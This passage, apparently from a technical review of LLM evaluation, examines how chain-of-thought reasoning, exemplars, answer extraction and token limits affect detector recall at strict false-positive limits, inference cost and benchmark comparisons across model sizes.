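Setting a strict threshold also takes many harmless examples. With 400 examples, a 1 percent limit on the false alarm rate allows only four false alarms, so one or two unusual messages can noticeably change the measured recall. The estimate is much steadier with 10,000 examples, where the same limit allows 100 false alarms.

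### How wrong flags become certain

Reasoning can reduce the number of false alarms and still make a strict limit on the false positive rate harder to meet. Llama 3 8B wrongly labeled 1,095 safe items "Unsafe" when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors but introduced 63 new ones, leaving 453. Recall at a 1% false positive rate didn't improve, because it depends on how high the remaining false alarms score.

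Chegini and colleagues tracked how the scores changed by cutting off the reasoning after each token and reading the verdict at that point. In one example, the model initially gave a safe message a 9 percent chance of being unsafe, but the probability rose to 99 percent as the model wrote more. A sentence that treats a message as suspicious influences the sentences after it, so the reasoning can become one-sided.

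Average scores for false alarms showed the same climb in both tasks. Some of it was inevitable, since these averages include only items that the model ended up flagging. But the scores approached 1, when anything just above 0.5 would have been enough to flag an item. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned safety detector gave many more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, including for items it got wrong.

A threshold can remove a false alarm with a score of 0.6 and keep a hit with a score of 0.9. If both score 0.99, it can't separate them. In the extreme case, the scores of flagged items contain no information at all, and a stricter limit removes hits and false alarms in equal proportion:

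recall at the limit = default recall × (allowed FPR ÷ default FPR)

For the fine-tuned safety detector with reasoning, this gives 76.9 × (1 ÷ 15.3), or about 5 percent. The measured recall was 13.8 percent, so the scores still helped a little. On the XSTest benchmark, they didn't help. The detector caught 97.4 percent of unsafe replies at the default threshold, with an FPR of 17.9 percent, but none at 1 percent FPR. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2 percent at 1 percent FPR.

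The formula also suggests that reasoning is safe to use when the default FPR is close to the limit, because the threshold barely has to move and the detector loses few hits. This happened on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 research, where QwQ-32B had a default FPR of only 2.4 percent with reasoning. Its recall at 1 percent FPR was 70.6 percent with reasoning and 26.6 percent without. The two other reasoning models also did much better with reasoning on this dataset.

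Reasoning can lower recall at 1% FPR even when the default FPR is low. The fine-tuned hallucination detector had a default FPR of 4.2 percent on CovidQA, but its recall at 1% FPR was 57.4 percent with reasoning and 68.8 percent without.

### Asking for confidence or certainty

Some providers don't return token probabilities, so an evaluator may have to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works poorly under a strict limit. In the safety tests with QwQ-32B, recall at 1% FPR was:

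| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the stated confidence scores, but they still did worse than direct answers scored by probability. Without reasoning, the stated scores had a recall of zero on five of the nine sets of results.

Stated and probability-based scores ranked the items similarly, so the likely cause is that models use only a few round numbers. Suppose a detector gives a score of 95 to 60 percent of unsafe messages and 5 percent of safe ones, and gives no message a higher score. A threshold of 95 gives a false positive rate of 5 percent, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so no threshold gives a rate of 1 percent.

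Asking for a confidence number in the prompt also roughly doubled QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning, from 8.1 percent in the main test to 16.8 percent. This happened even when the program ignored the stated number and used the label's probability. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence for the exact size of the loss from reasoning.

Another approach is to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it is, for example, 90 percent certain, which adds about 20 input tokens. With reasoning, this instruction raised recall at 1% FPR on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, from 21.5 to 40.1 percent for QwQ-32B and from 35.9 to 55.0 percent for K2-Think. The instruction helped direct answers less, but they remained better overall.

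### Combining the two modes

Chegini and colleagues got the most consistent results by running each item with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores. Suppose a safe message and an unsafe one both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.30 and 0.80 without it. Their averages are 0.645 and 0.895, so a threshold can separate them again.

On CovidQA, averaging the two modes raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR to 79.2 percent, higher than either mode alone. In the safety tests with five standard models, the average usually came close to the better mode on both accuracy and recall. For Qwen2.5-32B, however, recall at 1% FPR was 33.0 percent with the average, lower than the 36.1 percent with direct answers.

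*Reasoning's Razor* doesn't report token counts, but the extra cost is easy to estimate. Take a 200-token prompt, 300 tokens of reasoning, a one-token verdict and an output price five times the input price. In multiples of the price of one input token, the costs per item are:

direct answer = 200 + 5 × 1 = 205

reasoning = 200 + 5 × 301 = 1,705

both = 205 + 1,705 = 1,910

Using both reasoning and a direct answer takes 12 percent more output tokens than reasoning alone, and more than nine times as many as the direct answer alone.

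Most of that increase is avoidable when real cases are rare. A score can't exceed 1, so the average can reach a threshold t only if:

direct score ≥ 2t − 1

With a threshold of 0.8, any item with a direct score below 0.6 fails regardless of the reasoning result. The evaluator can get the direct scores first and run the reasoning only on items at 0.6 or above, without changing any verdicts. If 10 percent of items scored that high, the average output would fall from 1,910 tokens to about 376.

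### When the reasoning prompt also gives the task away

Other detection studies seem to show large gains from CoT prompts. In *Mis-prompt*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models equal numbers of sound questions and questions that contained mistakes, such as one asking how Thomas Edison won the Nobel Prize for Literature. A model passed the detection test if its reply pointed out that the question contained an error.

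The results use F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Averaged over the 13 models, detection F1 was 47.0 percent with the question alone and 75.2 percent with CoT. The question-only prompt did not mention errors, while the CoT prompt included the instruction to "check if there are any mistakes in the question" and explained what to do if the model found one. Much of the gain could come from telling the model what to look for. A fair test would use the same instruction in both prompts and ask for reasoning in only one.

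The few-shot results support this reading. One exemplar, showing a flawed question and a reply that pointed out the flaw, raised the average to 70.6 percent. Three exemplars raised it to 74.4 percent, almost as high as CoT. GPT-4o did slightly better with one exemplar (85.6 percent) than with CoT (82.2 percent).

F1 can also hide false alarms. When half the questions are flawed, a detector that flags every question has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, which gives an F1 of 66.7 percent. The CoT average is less than nine points above that. Zeng and colleagues don't report false positive rates or output tokens, so we can't tell from their results how many sound questions the models flagged or how many extra tokens the improvement required.

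### More flags without better ranking

Chain-of-thought prompting can raise F1 simply by pushing more scores over the threshold. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a list of a person's past diagnoses and test results and asked for the probability that the person would develop dementia within five years. This is a prediction task, but the model makes the same kind of yes-or-no decision as in detection.

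With a threshold of 0.5, CoT raised average F1 from 0.005 to 0.055 and recall from 0.3 to 3.4 percent, but it lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.391 to 0.351. This area is the average precision over all levels of recall, so it is higher when a detector ranks real cases above the others. CoT produced more positive predictions but ranked people less well by this measure. Lowering the threshold would also have produced more positive predictions, without using extra tokens.

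All the correct positive predictions came from Qwen2.5-7B. The other model, Qwen3-8B, never gave an actual case a score of 0.5 or more under either prompt. It also had hidden reasoning switched on throughout, so for that model the experiment compared visible reasoning with no visible reasoning. Su and colleagues capped replies at 1,024 tokens but don't report how many tokens the models used.

A second experiment comes closer to showing that the reasoning itself caused harm. The researchers fine-tuned the same two models on patient records, using three formats for the answer. The table shows ROC area:

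| Trained to write | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Explanation, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then explanation | 0.814 | 0.788 |

The explanations were the same in both orders, so poor explanations alone can't account for the loss. GPT-5.4 had written them after seeing the correct label. At test time, a model trained to explain first had to write its own explanation without knowing the answer, then base its label on that text. Putting the label first avoided this dependence. It would also let a program save tokens by stopping the reply as soon as the label appeared.

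In a larger set of training runs, the best explanation-first model made 86 false alarms and 112 misses on 853 people, while the best label-only model made 26 false alarms and 98 misses. The label-only model made fewer errors of both kinds, so it does better here however the two are weighted. However, these models learned from explanations written with the answer already known, so the result applies less directly to a model that reasons only because it is prompted to.

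### Reasoning that changes the bias

In some tasks, no prompt helps much because the text may not contain the evidence. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, collected arguments from people who had reported what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even if it was factually correct.

With a simple prompt, the models labeled most of these arguments truthful. The researchers then wrote four prompts with more detail and a CoT version of each. In the smaller models, CoT reversed the bias and led to more "deceptive" verdicts, which raised F1 for deceptive texts and lowered it for truthful ones. The larger models mostly kept their bias toward "truthful".

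Neither bias reflected an ability to detect deception. On the belief-based texts, the best F1 scores were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57, close to chance. One CoT prompt reached 0.73, but largely because the model labelled everything deceptive. An evaluator who saw only that score might have concluded that reasoning improved detection. Velutharambath and colleagues limited their prompt tests to a held-out set to save money, but they compared the prompts by F1, precision and recall rather than by tokens.

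Better exemplars sometimes reduce false alarms without this kind of shift. In the clinical notes test, Ahmed and colleagues compared a prompt with no exemplars, ten random exemplars, and ten that a program retrieved because they resembled the note under review. These are the approximate results for GPT-4.1:

| Prompt | Flawed notes flagged, of 475 | Sound notes flagged, of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 305 | 125 |
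| Ten random exemplars | 320 | 110 |
| Ten retrieved exemplars | 319 | 95 |

With retrieved exemplars, the model caught about as many errors as with random ones and raised 15 fewer false alarms. Some of the retrieved exemplars were correct notes written in a similar style, which may have shown the model that unusual abbreviations or stock phrases weren't errors. According to the paper's abstract, random exemplars increased false alarms, but these results show a decrease. In the money-laundering test, by contrast, exemplars lowered both hits and false alarms.

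The clinical study cites earlier work by Cai and colleagues but didn't test CoT itself. They found that models without extended reasoning were better at detecting medical errors, while reasoning models were better at correcting them. A hospital could therefore screen every note with direct answers and use reasoning only on notes that need a correction.

Retrieval used 11 percent more tokens than random exemplars and took an average of 1.6 seconds per note. The study doesn't separate input tokens from output tokens or give the token count for the prompt without exemplars, so the number of each that ten notes add to a request is unknown.

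## How the trade changes with model size

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They tested models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters and saw gains only in those with around 100 billion or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did with examples that showed only the answers. Size seemed to help models get the steps right. At 62 billion parameters, Google's PaLM failed some problems because it misunderstood the question or left out a step, and it solved many of these at 540 billion.

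CoT no longer requires a very large model to improve accuracy. In the *Token Signature* tests, it raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, from 8 to 72 percent. The main change is that developers now train small models on step-by-step solutions, often written by a larger model, or reward them for reaching correct answers after reasoning.

### Small models gain most on easy questions

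*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, at sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. On simple reasoning, such as school arithmetic and date calculations, thinking helped most in models below 4 to 8 billion parameters, and above that size the gain was mostly close to zero. On questions that mainly required recalling or finding a fact, thinking made almost no difference at any size.

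The size at which reasoning stops helping depends on how hard the questions are. These are the results for the largest model, with thinking off and then on:

| Questions | Accuracy | Words written |
|---|---|---|
| First-grade arithmetic | 97.4% → 100% | 47 → 320 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% → 91.5% | 118 → 1,022 |
| Dates, easiest level | 95.9% → 99.4% | 71 → 261 |
| Dates, middle level | 32.2% → 52.5% | 309 → 2,486 |
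| Dates, hardest level | 8.7% → 45.4% | 324 → 3,336 |

Each extra point of accuracy took about 107 extra words on first-grade arithmetic but about 54 on GSM8K, because there were more mistakes to correct. Written reasoning adds little when a model can already do the calculation without it, so a small detector might need to write out its reasoning to check the length of Victoria's reign when a large one doesn't.

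### When a small model loses the instruction

A CoT prompt requires a model to reason, choose from a fixed set of answers, and put its choice where a program can find it. Small models often do only some of these.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) gave 12 models two French translations of a sentence and asked which one fitted the preceding sentence. With step-by-step instructions, Llama 3.2 3B got 50 percent right, the same as guessing. Its accuracy depended so heavily on the order of the options that it must have picked the option in the same position about 99 percent of the time.

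Llama 3.2 also rarely wrote more than ten tokens, even when prompted to reason. The same prompt produced an average of 227 tokens from Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) and 279 from Llama 3.3 70B. An evaluator who recorded only the prompt and the score might conclude that reasoning didn't help Llama 3.2, when the model had hardly reasoned. Output length is a simple check on whether a chain-of-thought prompt got a model to reason.

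In a second test, the models wrote the translations themselves, and the models that already translated well gained more from reasoning. Ataee and colleagues call this the "wise get wiser" effect. For sentences with difficult pronouns, the correlation between a model's score without reasoning and its gain from reasoning ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, depending on the quality measure. The pattern was weaker for word choice and had exceptions. When choosing between translations with difficult pronouns, GPT-4o improved from 92 to 97 percent with reasoning, but GPT-4 fell from 95 to 88 percent.

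This seems to contradict the Qwen3 results, where the smallest models gained most, but the two tests differed. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason in training, while most of the small models in the translation test had only the prompt to guide them. The Qwen3 questions were also too easy to leave the large models much room to improve. Training on reasoning isn't always enough, though, because the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 8B and 14B translated worse with the longer instructions.

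### Right answers in the wrong format

In *Evaluating LLMs and Prompting Strategies for Automated Hardware Diagnosis from Textual User-Reports*, Caminha, Silva and colleagues (2025) tested format failures on a task similar to detection. They gave 29 models 853 descriptions of computer faults and asked which of eight components caused each one. Each reply had to include a short piece of code, called a dictionary, that named the component exactly as the prompt did. The table shows F1 scores for some of the models, where 1 is perfect.

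| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | CoT | CoT and few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.651 | 0.646 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | 0.199 | 0.393 | 0.206 | 0.328 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.717 | 0.727 |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 0.474 | 0.708 | 0.475 | 0.605 |
| Yi-6B | 0.272 | 0.702 | 0.013 | 0.462 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.758 | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.746 |

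Qwen2.5-1.5B scored zero with the plain prompt, far worse than it would have done by guessing. Caminha and colleagues found that the weakest models often named the right component in an ordinary sentence but left out the dictionary, so the program couldn't read the answer. Exemplars fixed most of this. (The paper's text puts both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Yi-6B below 0.02 with the zero-shot and CoT prompts. According to its table, Qwen failed only with the zero-shot prompt and Yi only with CoT.)

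The CoT prompt instructed the model to explain its reasoning first but also to respond only with the dictionary, and this conflict may have made Yi-6B's results worse. Larger models handled the conflicting instructions. GPT-4o gained 0.037 from CoT, a little over twice the standard error of a single score, and almost nothing from exemplars.

A small model can avoid these failures. Gemma 2 2B scored about the same with all four prompts, and its scores were close to those of models more than 30 times its size. The 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1 scored poorly with every one, although its developers had trained it to reason.

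The study used an average of 522 input tokens and 134 output tokens per request but doesn't break these down by prompt. Before adding exemplars to every request, an evaluator could rescore the replies with a more lenient rule, such as one that accepts a component's name anywhere in the text.

### Two 8B models and the same exemplars

Exemplars don't help every small model. In *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), models had to label social media posts with the writer's emotion, thinking style, stance and intent, and give all four labels in JSON, a text format with named fields. Adding five worked exemplars lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on stance from 50.8 to 45.1 percent but raised Qwen3-8B's from 23.7 to 66.2 percent.

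Zhong and colleagues found that models of this size often broke the JSON format or invented labels that weren't on the list. This probably explains why Qwen's starting score of 23.7 percent was below the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing randomly among the three stance labels. If 66 percent of Qwen's readable replies were right under both prompts, that starting score would mean only about 36 percent of its replies were readable.

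Llama's loss in accuracy is less certain than Qwen's gain of more than 40 percentage points. The published scores fit a test set of about 308 posts, so Llama classified about 17 fewer posts correctly. If the two runs were independent, chance could easily explain a difference that small, but not one as large as Qwen's.

The researchers also limited replies to 128 tokens. The JSON record might take 30 to 40 tokens, leaving fewer than 100 for reasoning. A model that reasoned for longer would run out of tokens before completing the record. They don't report how often this happened.

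### Do large models write too much?

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) argues that large models lose accuracy by writing more than they need to. The study tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. The large models (at least 70 billion parameters) did better than the small ones (at most 10 billion) on 715 problems, but the small models did better on 115, by an average of 28.4 points.

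Hakim then tested four large models and three small ones on those 115 problems with three prompts. The control was the original prompt, the brief prompt set a limit such as 50 words or one sentence of explanation, and the direct prompt asked for only the answer.

| Prompt | Large models, accuracy | Large models, median output tokens | Small models, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40.2% | 197 | 84.4% |
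| Brief | 66.5% | 78 | 81.3% |
| Direct | 61.7% | 57 | 69.5% |

With the brief prompt, the large models gained 26.3 points and wrote 60 percent fewer tokens. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions), they overtook the small models. Hakim concludes that long replies had been hiding the large models' ability.

The main weakness is how Hakim chose the problems. The 115 problems were ones that large models had often failed with the control prompt, so almost any change of prompt could have raised their scores. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 problems correctly with each of two prompts, but 100 answers change from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong:

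| Problems | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 that the model failed with prompt A | 0% | 50% |
| 800 that it solved with prompt A | 100% | 87.5% |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% |

An evaluator who tested prompt B only on the 200 failures would report a gain of 50 points because of regression to the mean, even though neither prompt is better.

The same effect predicts much of what Hakim found. The small models had done unusually well on the chosen problems, so their scores should fall with a new prompt, and they did. The large models should return to their usual lead. They averaged 78.7 percent on the other problems, against 68.2 percent for the small models, so the fact that they overtook the small models on two benchmarks is not strong evidence that brevity helps. Running the control prompt again couldn't reveal this effect, because the models always picked the most probable token and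 would have given essentially the same replies.

Hakim also chose the large models partly because they were more prone to overthinking, and describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound. Two of the four, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek 67B, fall below the study's threshold for a large model. The model list describes DeepSeek 67B as a base model, which normally means its developers hadn't trained it to follow instructions. It scored only 8 to 35 percent on the selected problems, so it may have lowered the large models' average for reasons unrelated to size.

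### Answer extraction and token limits

The scoring rules could also have favored the brief prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the control prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief prompt also asked for the letter of the chosen option. The scoring program marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find a letter. A model could therefore fail with the control prompt by giving the right answer in words and pass with the brief prompt by giving the letter, even if both replies were the same length.

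Longer replies also give the program more chances to misread the answer. Under one of its rules, it took the first isolated letter from A to D in the final sentence. If a reply ended "A magnet attracts iron", a program following that rule literally would record option A.

Hakim checked 200 random replies and found that the program had read 98.5 percent correctly. At that rate, it would have misread about 690 of the study's 46,035 replies. These errors would tend to be concentrated in the 115 problems, which were chosen because large models did unexpectedly badly on them. Those problems account for only 3,565 replies, so even some of the 690 errors could affect their results.

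The 512-token limit is a smaller concern. With the control prompt, the large models' median reply was 197 tokens, so most replies had room to finish. Some longer ones may have reached the limit before giving an answer, and the brief prompt would have prevented this. The study doesn't report how many replies reached the limit.

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, is the closest of the five benchmarks to detection, and there the brief prompt didn't reduce the gap. The small models' lead was 23.5 points with the control prompt and 24.3 with the brief one. (An appendix table reports a small gain for the large models on BoolQ. Both results could be right if the small models gained about as much.)

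Hakim suggests that these questions need a longer explanation because the evidence is spread across several sentences. A simpler explanation is that the brief prompt for BoolQ was less strict than the control. The control prompt already told the model to answer with only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason.

Running both prompts on all 1,485 problems would show whether brevity helps overall. A gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems is about 30 extra correct answers per model. If the brief prompt lowered accuracy on the other 1,370 problems by 2.2 points, that would cancel the gain.

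An evaluator could isolate the effect of brevity on the 115 problems by adding a reworded control prompt that asks for the letter but doesn't limit length. The control prompt's gain would measure the combined effect of selection and easier answer extraction, so only the brief prompt's advantage over the control would be evidence that brevity helps.

Tests on problems that researchers didn't select in this way show much smaller effects. When Lee and colleagues told models to be concise, for example, replies became shorter and accuracy on mathematics questions barely changed. Asking a large model to be brief is therefore a reasonable way to save tokens, but an evaluator shouldn't expect it to raise accuracy by 26 points.

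### A small model that reasons or a large one that answers briefly

An evaluator can often choose between a cheap model that writes a lot and an expensive one that writes little. Counting only output, the cheap model costs less if:

cheap model's tokens ÷ expensive model's tokens < expensive model's price ÷ cheap model's price

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports almost equal accuracy for two models on 200 mathematics, programming and science questions. The prices per million tokens follow from the reported costs and token counts.

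| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max effort | GPT-5.4, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Output tokens per question | 83,585 | 3,177 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.28 | $15 |
| Output cost for 200 questions | $4.70 | $9.50 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at about a fifty-third of the price per token, so it cost half as much. But if both models generated 100 tokens per second, its average reply would take 14 minutes, compared with 32 seconds for GPT-5.4.

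This is only an approximate comparison of small and large models. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.4's size, and at medium effort the model reasons briefly rather than answering directly. Du and colleagues also chose the questions on which token use varied most between models, so the ratio of 26 is probably higher than it would be on ordinary questions.

A model with a lower price per token isn't always better value. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at max effort, was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4 and cost $12.60 for the same questions. Hidden reasoning also raises the cost of very cheap models. When choosing models for tasks that use software tools, *Switchcraft* (2026) found that it pushed GPT-5-nano's cost per request well above what its low token price would suggest.

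Within a model family, a smaller model can write more tokens than a larger one and still score lower. Qwen3.5 9B scored 21.5 percent on OckBench and wrote 4.4 times as many tokens as the 397B version, which scored 67.5 percent. *When2Think* (2026) found the same pattern for the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 on mathematics problems. These small models may keep generating tokens because they have not reached a convincing answer.

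*The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that a fixed output limit cut off the reasoning of larger models more often. In one comparison, a 27B model scored 95.5 percent without thinking and 18.4 percent with it, because most of its reasoning didn't fit within the limit. Setting the same limit for every model could therefore make the largest one look worst.

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to price. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) lists a cloud price of $3.60 per million tokens for both Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B. On the researchers' own hardware, the 397B model was cheaper, at 14 cents per million tokens compared with 18 cents for the 27B model. The 397B model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, while the 27B model uses all 27 billion.

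For a detector, the large model can answer in one token, so the input makes up most of its cost. Suppose the prompt is 200 tokens long, output costs five times as much as input for both models, and the large model costs k times as much per token. If the small model writes n tokens, the costs are:

large model, direct answer = k × (200 + 5)

small model, with reasoning = 200 + 5n

The small model is cheaper if it writes fewer than about 2,100 tokens at the OckBench pair's price ratio of 53. The limit falls to about 250 tokens at a ratio of 7, which is roughly the price ratio between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-397B on Wani and colleagues' list.

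Reasoning tokens can be worth using on hard problems. On 500 of the most difficult MATH questions, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models made far fewer errors than non-reasoning models, at 10 to 100 times the cost per question. But Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning can lower recall when a detector has a strict limit on false alarms, so an evaluator should compare detection with and without reasoning at that limit.

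## How prompt choices distort benchmark comparisons

With a vanilla prompt, Qwen 2.5 14B beats the larger Qwen 2.5 32B by 11 points on MMLU. With zero-shot CoT, the 32B model wins by 3 points. Sypherd and colleagues gave both models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the same 1,531 questions under each prompt:

| Prompt | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | 32B minus 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 76.4% | 65.3% | −11.1 | 51.1% |
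| Four answer-only exemplars | 78.4% | 77.3% | −1.1 | 58.8% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 81.4% | 84.5% | +3.1 | 69.4% |
| Four worked exemplars | 81.8% | 85.2% | +3.4 | 65.7% |

Each score has a standard error of about one point. Chance could easily explain the 1.1-point gap, but not the 11.1-point one. The 32B model's leads with CoT are two to three times their standard errors, so they are probably real too.

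Comparisons are even less reliable when the models use different prompts. Llama with zero-shot CoT scored 4 points higher than Qwen 32B with the vanilla prompt, although Qwen 32B was 14 to 20 points ahead whenever both used the same prompt. Someone who collected one published score per model without checking the prompts could conclude that the smallest model was better than the largest.

### Did the program misread the answers?

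Sypherd and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of extra tokens but struggle to beat smaller ones when the prompt is short. Errors in answer extraction could also explain the reversal. The prompts gave no format instructions, and Qwen 32B's vanilla replies averaged 249 tokens, compared with 162 for the 14B model, so the scoring program had more chances to miss the 32B model's answers.

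The results with answer-only exemplars support this explanation. The exemplars raised Qwen 32B's score by 12 points and the 14B model's by only 2. Four solved questions add little knowledge of MMLU's subjects, but they show the model how to write its answer. If the whole 12 points came from the format, the program had missed about one in six of the 32B model's correct answers to the vanilla prompt. The further 7 points from zero-shot CoT could then come from reasoning.

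On GSM8K, where the program looks for a number instead of a letter, the order didn't reverse. With the vanilla prompt, Qwen 32B scored 83.4 percent and the 14B model scored 81.2. The evidence is still indirect, but Sypherd and colleagues published the models' replies, so another researcher could settle the question by rescoring them with a more lenient rule.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

When Google launched Gemini in 2023, it compared MMLU scores obtained with different prompting techniques. Its public Gemini page put Gemini Ultra's 90.0 percent beside GPT-4's 86.4 percent and noted the difference in technique in a footnote.

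GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five examples. *Gemini* (2023) describes a more elaborate method for Gemini Ultra, which wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, the program took their answer. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using separate validation questions.

The report also gives results with matched methods:

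| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five exemplars | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought, with fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with five examples in the prompt, and Gemini Ultra led by about the same amount with 32 chains of thought. The public page compared the higher of Gemini's two scores with the lower of GPT-4's, which gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points.

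Gemini Ultra's score was also the first above 89.8 percent, the benchmark's estimate for human experts. Passing that mark depended on the fallback, since a plain vote over the 32 chains gave only 85.0 percent. At 350 tokens per chain, roughly what the Qwen models wrote on MMLU, 32 chains come to about 11,200 tokens per question, while a five-exemplar prompt can get its answer in one token.

The effect was larger for the smaller Gemini Pro. The report's main entry for this model was 79.1 percent with eight chains, 9 points above GPT-3.5's score with five exemplars. When both models used five exemplars, the lead was only 1.8 points. In an independent test, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) found that Gemini Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

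### Unequal exemplars and unequal effort

The GSM8K results in the Gemini report were obtained with different methods for different models. Gemini Ultra's 94.4 percent came from a vote over 32 samples, GPT-4's 92.0 percent from further training plus five worked examples in the prompt, and Claude 2's 88.0 percent from a prompt with no examples. Other models were given five or eight examples. The table labels each score with its method, but the gaps between scores can't be read as differences in ability alone.

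The number of exemplars alone can make one model falsely appear better than another. In the GSM8K tests by Sypherd and colleagues, Qwen 14B scored 88.8 percent with three worked exemplars, and Qwen 32B scored 84.3 percent with one. That gap of 4.5 points is more than three times its standard error, so a significance test would detect it, but the difference in exemplars caused it. With one exemplar each, the 14B and 32B models scored 84.5 and 84.3 percent, and with eight each they scored 88.9 and 89.2 percent.

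Unequal reasoning effort can also distort a comparison, as when one model runs at its default setting and another at its maximum. Using the same effort label for both helps, but it doesn't make their costs equal. At max effort, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index but cost less than half as much per task. An evaluator could instead match the models by cost or output tokens, which might mean using different effort labels. These comparisons measure different things, so the evaluator has to say whether the models were matched by effort label, cost or output tokens.

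### When the limit cuts off the answer

In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) gave seven open models the same prompts, token limits and scoring rules, but one model's scores still became almost meaningless.

On GSM8K, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning scored 4.2 percent with a zero-shot prompt, 0.8 percent with a chain-of-thought prompt and 2.1 percent with worked exemplars. The scoring program found no answer in 96 to 98 percent of its replies, probably because most of them reached the 512-token limit before giving one. The average reply was about 2,000 characters long, or roughly 500 tokens. This is a simpler explanation than the one Manik and Wang mainly give, which is that the model failed to work with the shared test setup.

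The few replies that contained an answer suggest a much more capable model. Each prompt had 238 questions, so the published rates correspond to 20 readable answers across the three prompts, of which 17 (85 percent) were correct. Those questions were probably easier and needed less reasoning, so 85 percent isn't a fair estimate of the model's ability either, and getting one would require a run with a higher limit.

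The model also did badly on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, for a different reason. With the zero-shot prompt, it scored 30.3 percent under the strict scoring rule and 84.9 percent under a lenient rule that searched the whole reply. The strict rule found an answer in every reply, but apparently often the wrong one, so a count of missing answers wouldn't have revealed the problem. The lenient score may be too high, since a broad search can pick up a correct letter that the model mentioned but didn't choose.

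The shared CoT prompts for multiple-choice questions were also contradictory, asking for reasoning but allowing only an answer. Manik and Wang tested four of the models with a corrected version that allowed up to four short reasoning steps, followed by the answer on a separate last line. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57.9 to 89.3 percent, although the share of missing answers also rose, from 3.3 to 7.4 percent.

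They found another error in their prepared version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where option A was correct for all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning scored at least 99.6 percent on this version under every prompt. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompts and the extraction rule, it scored between 0.6 and 10.0 percent, while always choosing A would have scored 23.8 percent. A model that favors A, or a program that reads unclear replies as A, would produce a near-perfect score on the unshuffled version without any knowledge of the subject. The same could happen in a detection test if every item contained an error and the program counted unclear replies as "Yes".

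### Choosing the best prompt on the test questions

An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports the highest score will usually overstate the model's accuracy, because the winning prompt is partly a lucky one. Suppose all the prompts are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with standard error s. The expected excess of the best score is about:

| Prompts tried | Expected excess |
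|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 × s |
| 5 | 1.16 × s |
| 10 | 1.54 × s |
| 20 | 1.87 × s |

For a test of 600 items and an accuracy near 60 percent, the standard error is 2 points, so the highest-scoring of five equally accurate prompts would appear, on average, about 2.3 points better than it is. The real excess is usually smaller, because prompts tested on the same questions tend to produce correct answers to the same ones.

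The distortion is worse when only one model gets its best prompt and the others keep their defaults. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested this with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found meaningful changes in rank. A developer who reports results from the prompt that worked best during development could therefore distort a leaderboard without intending to.

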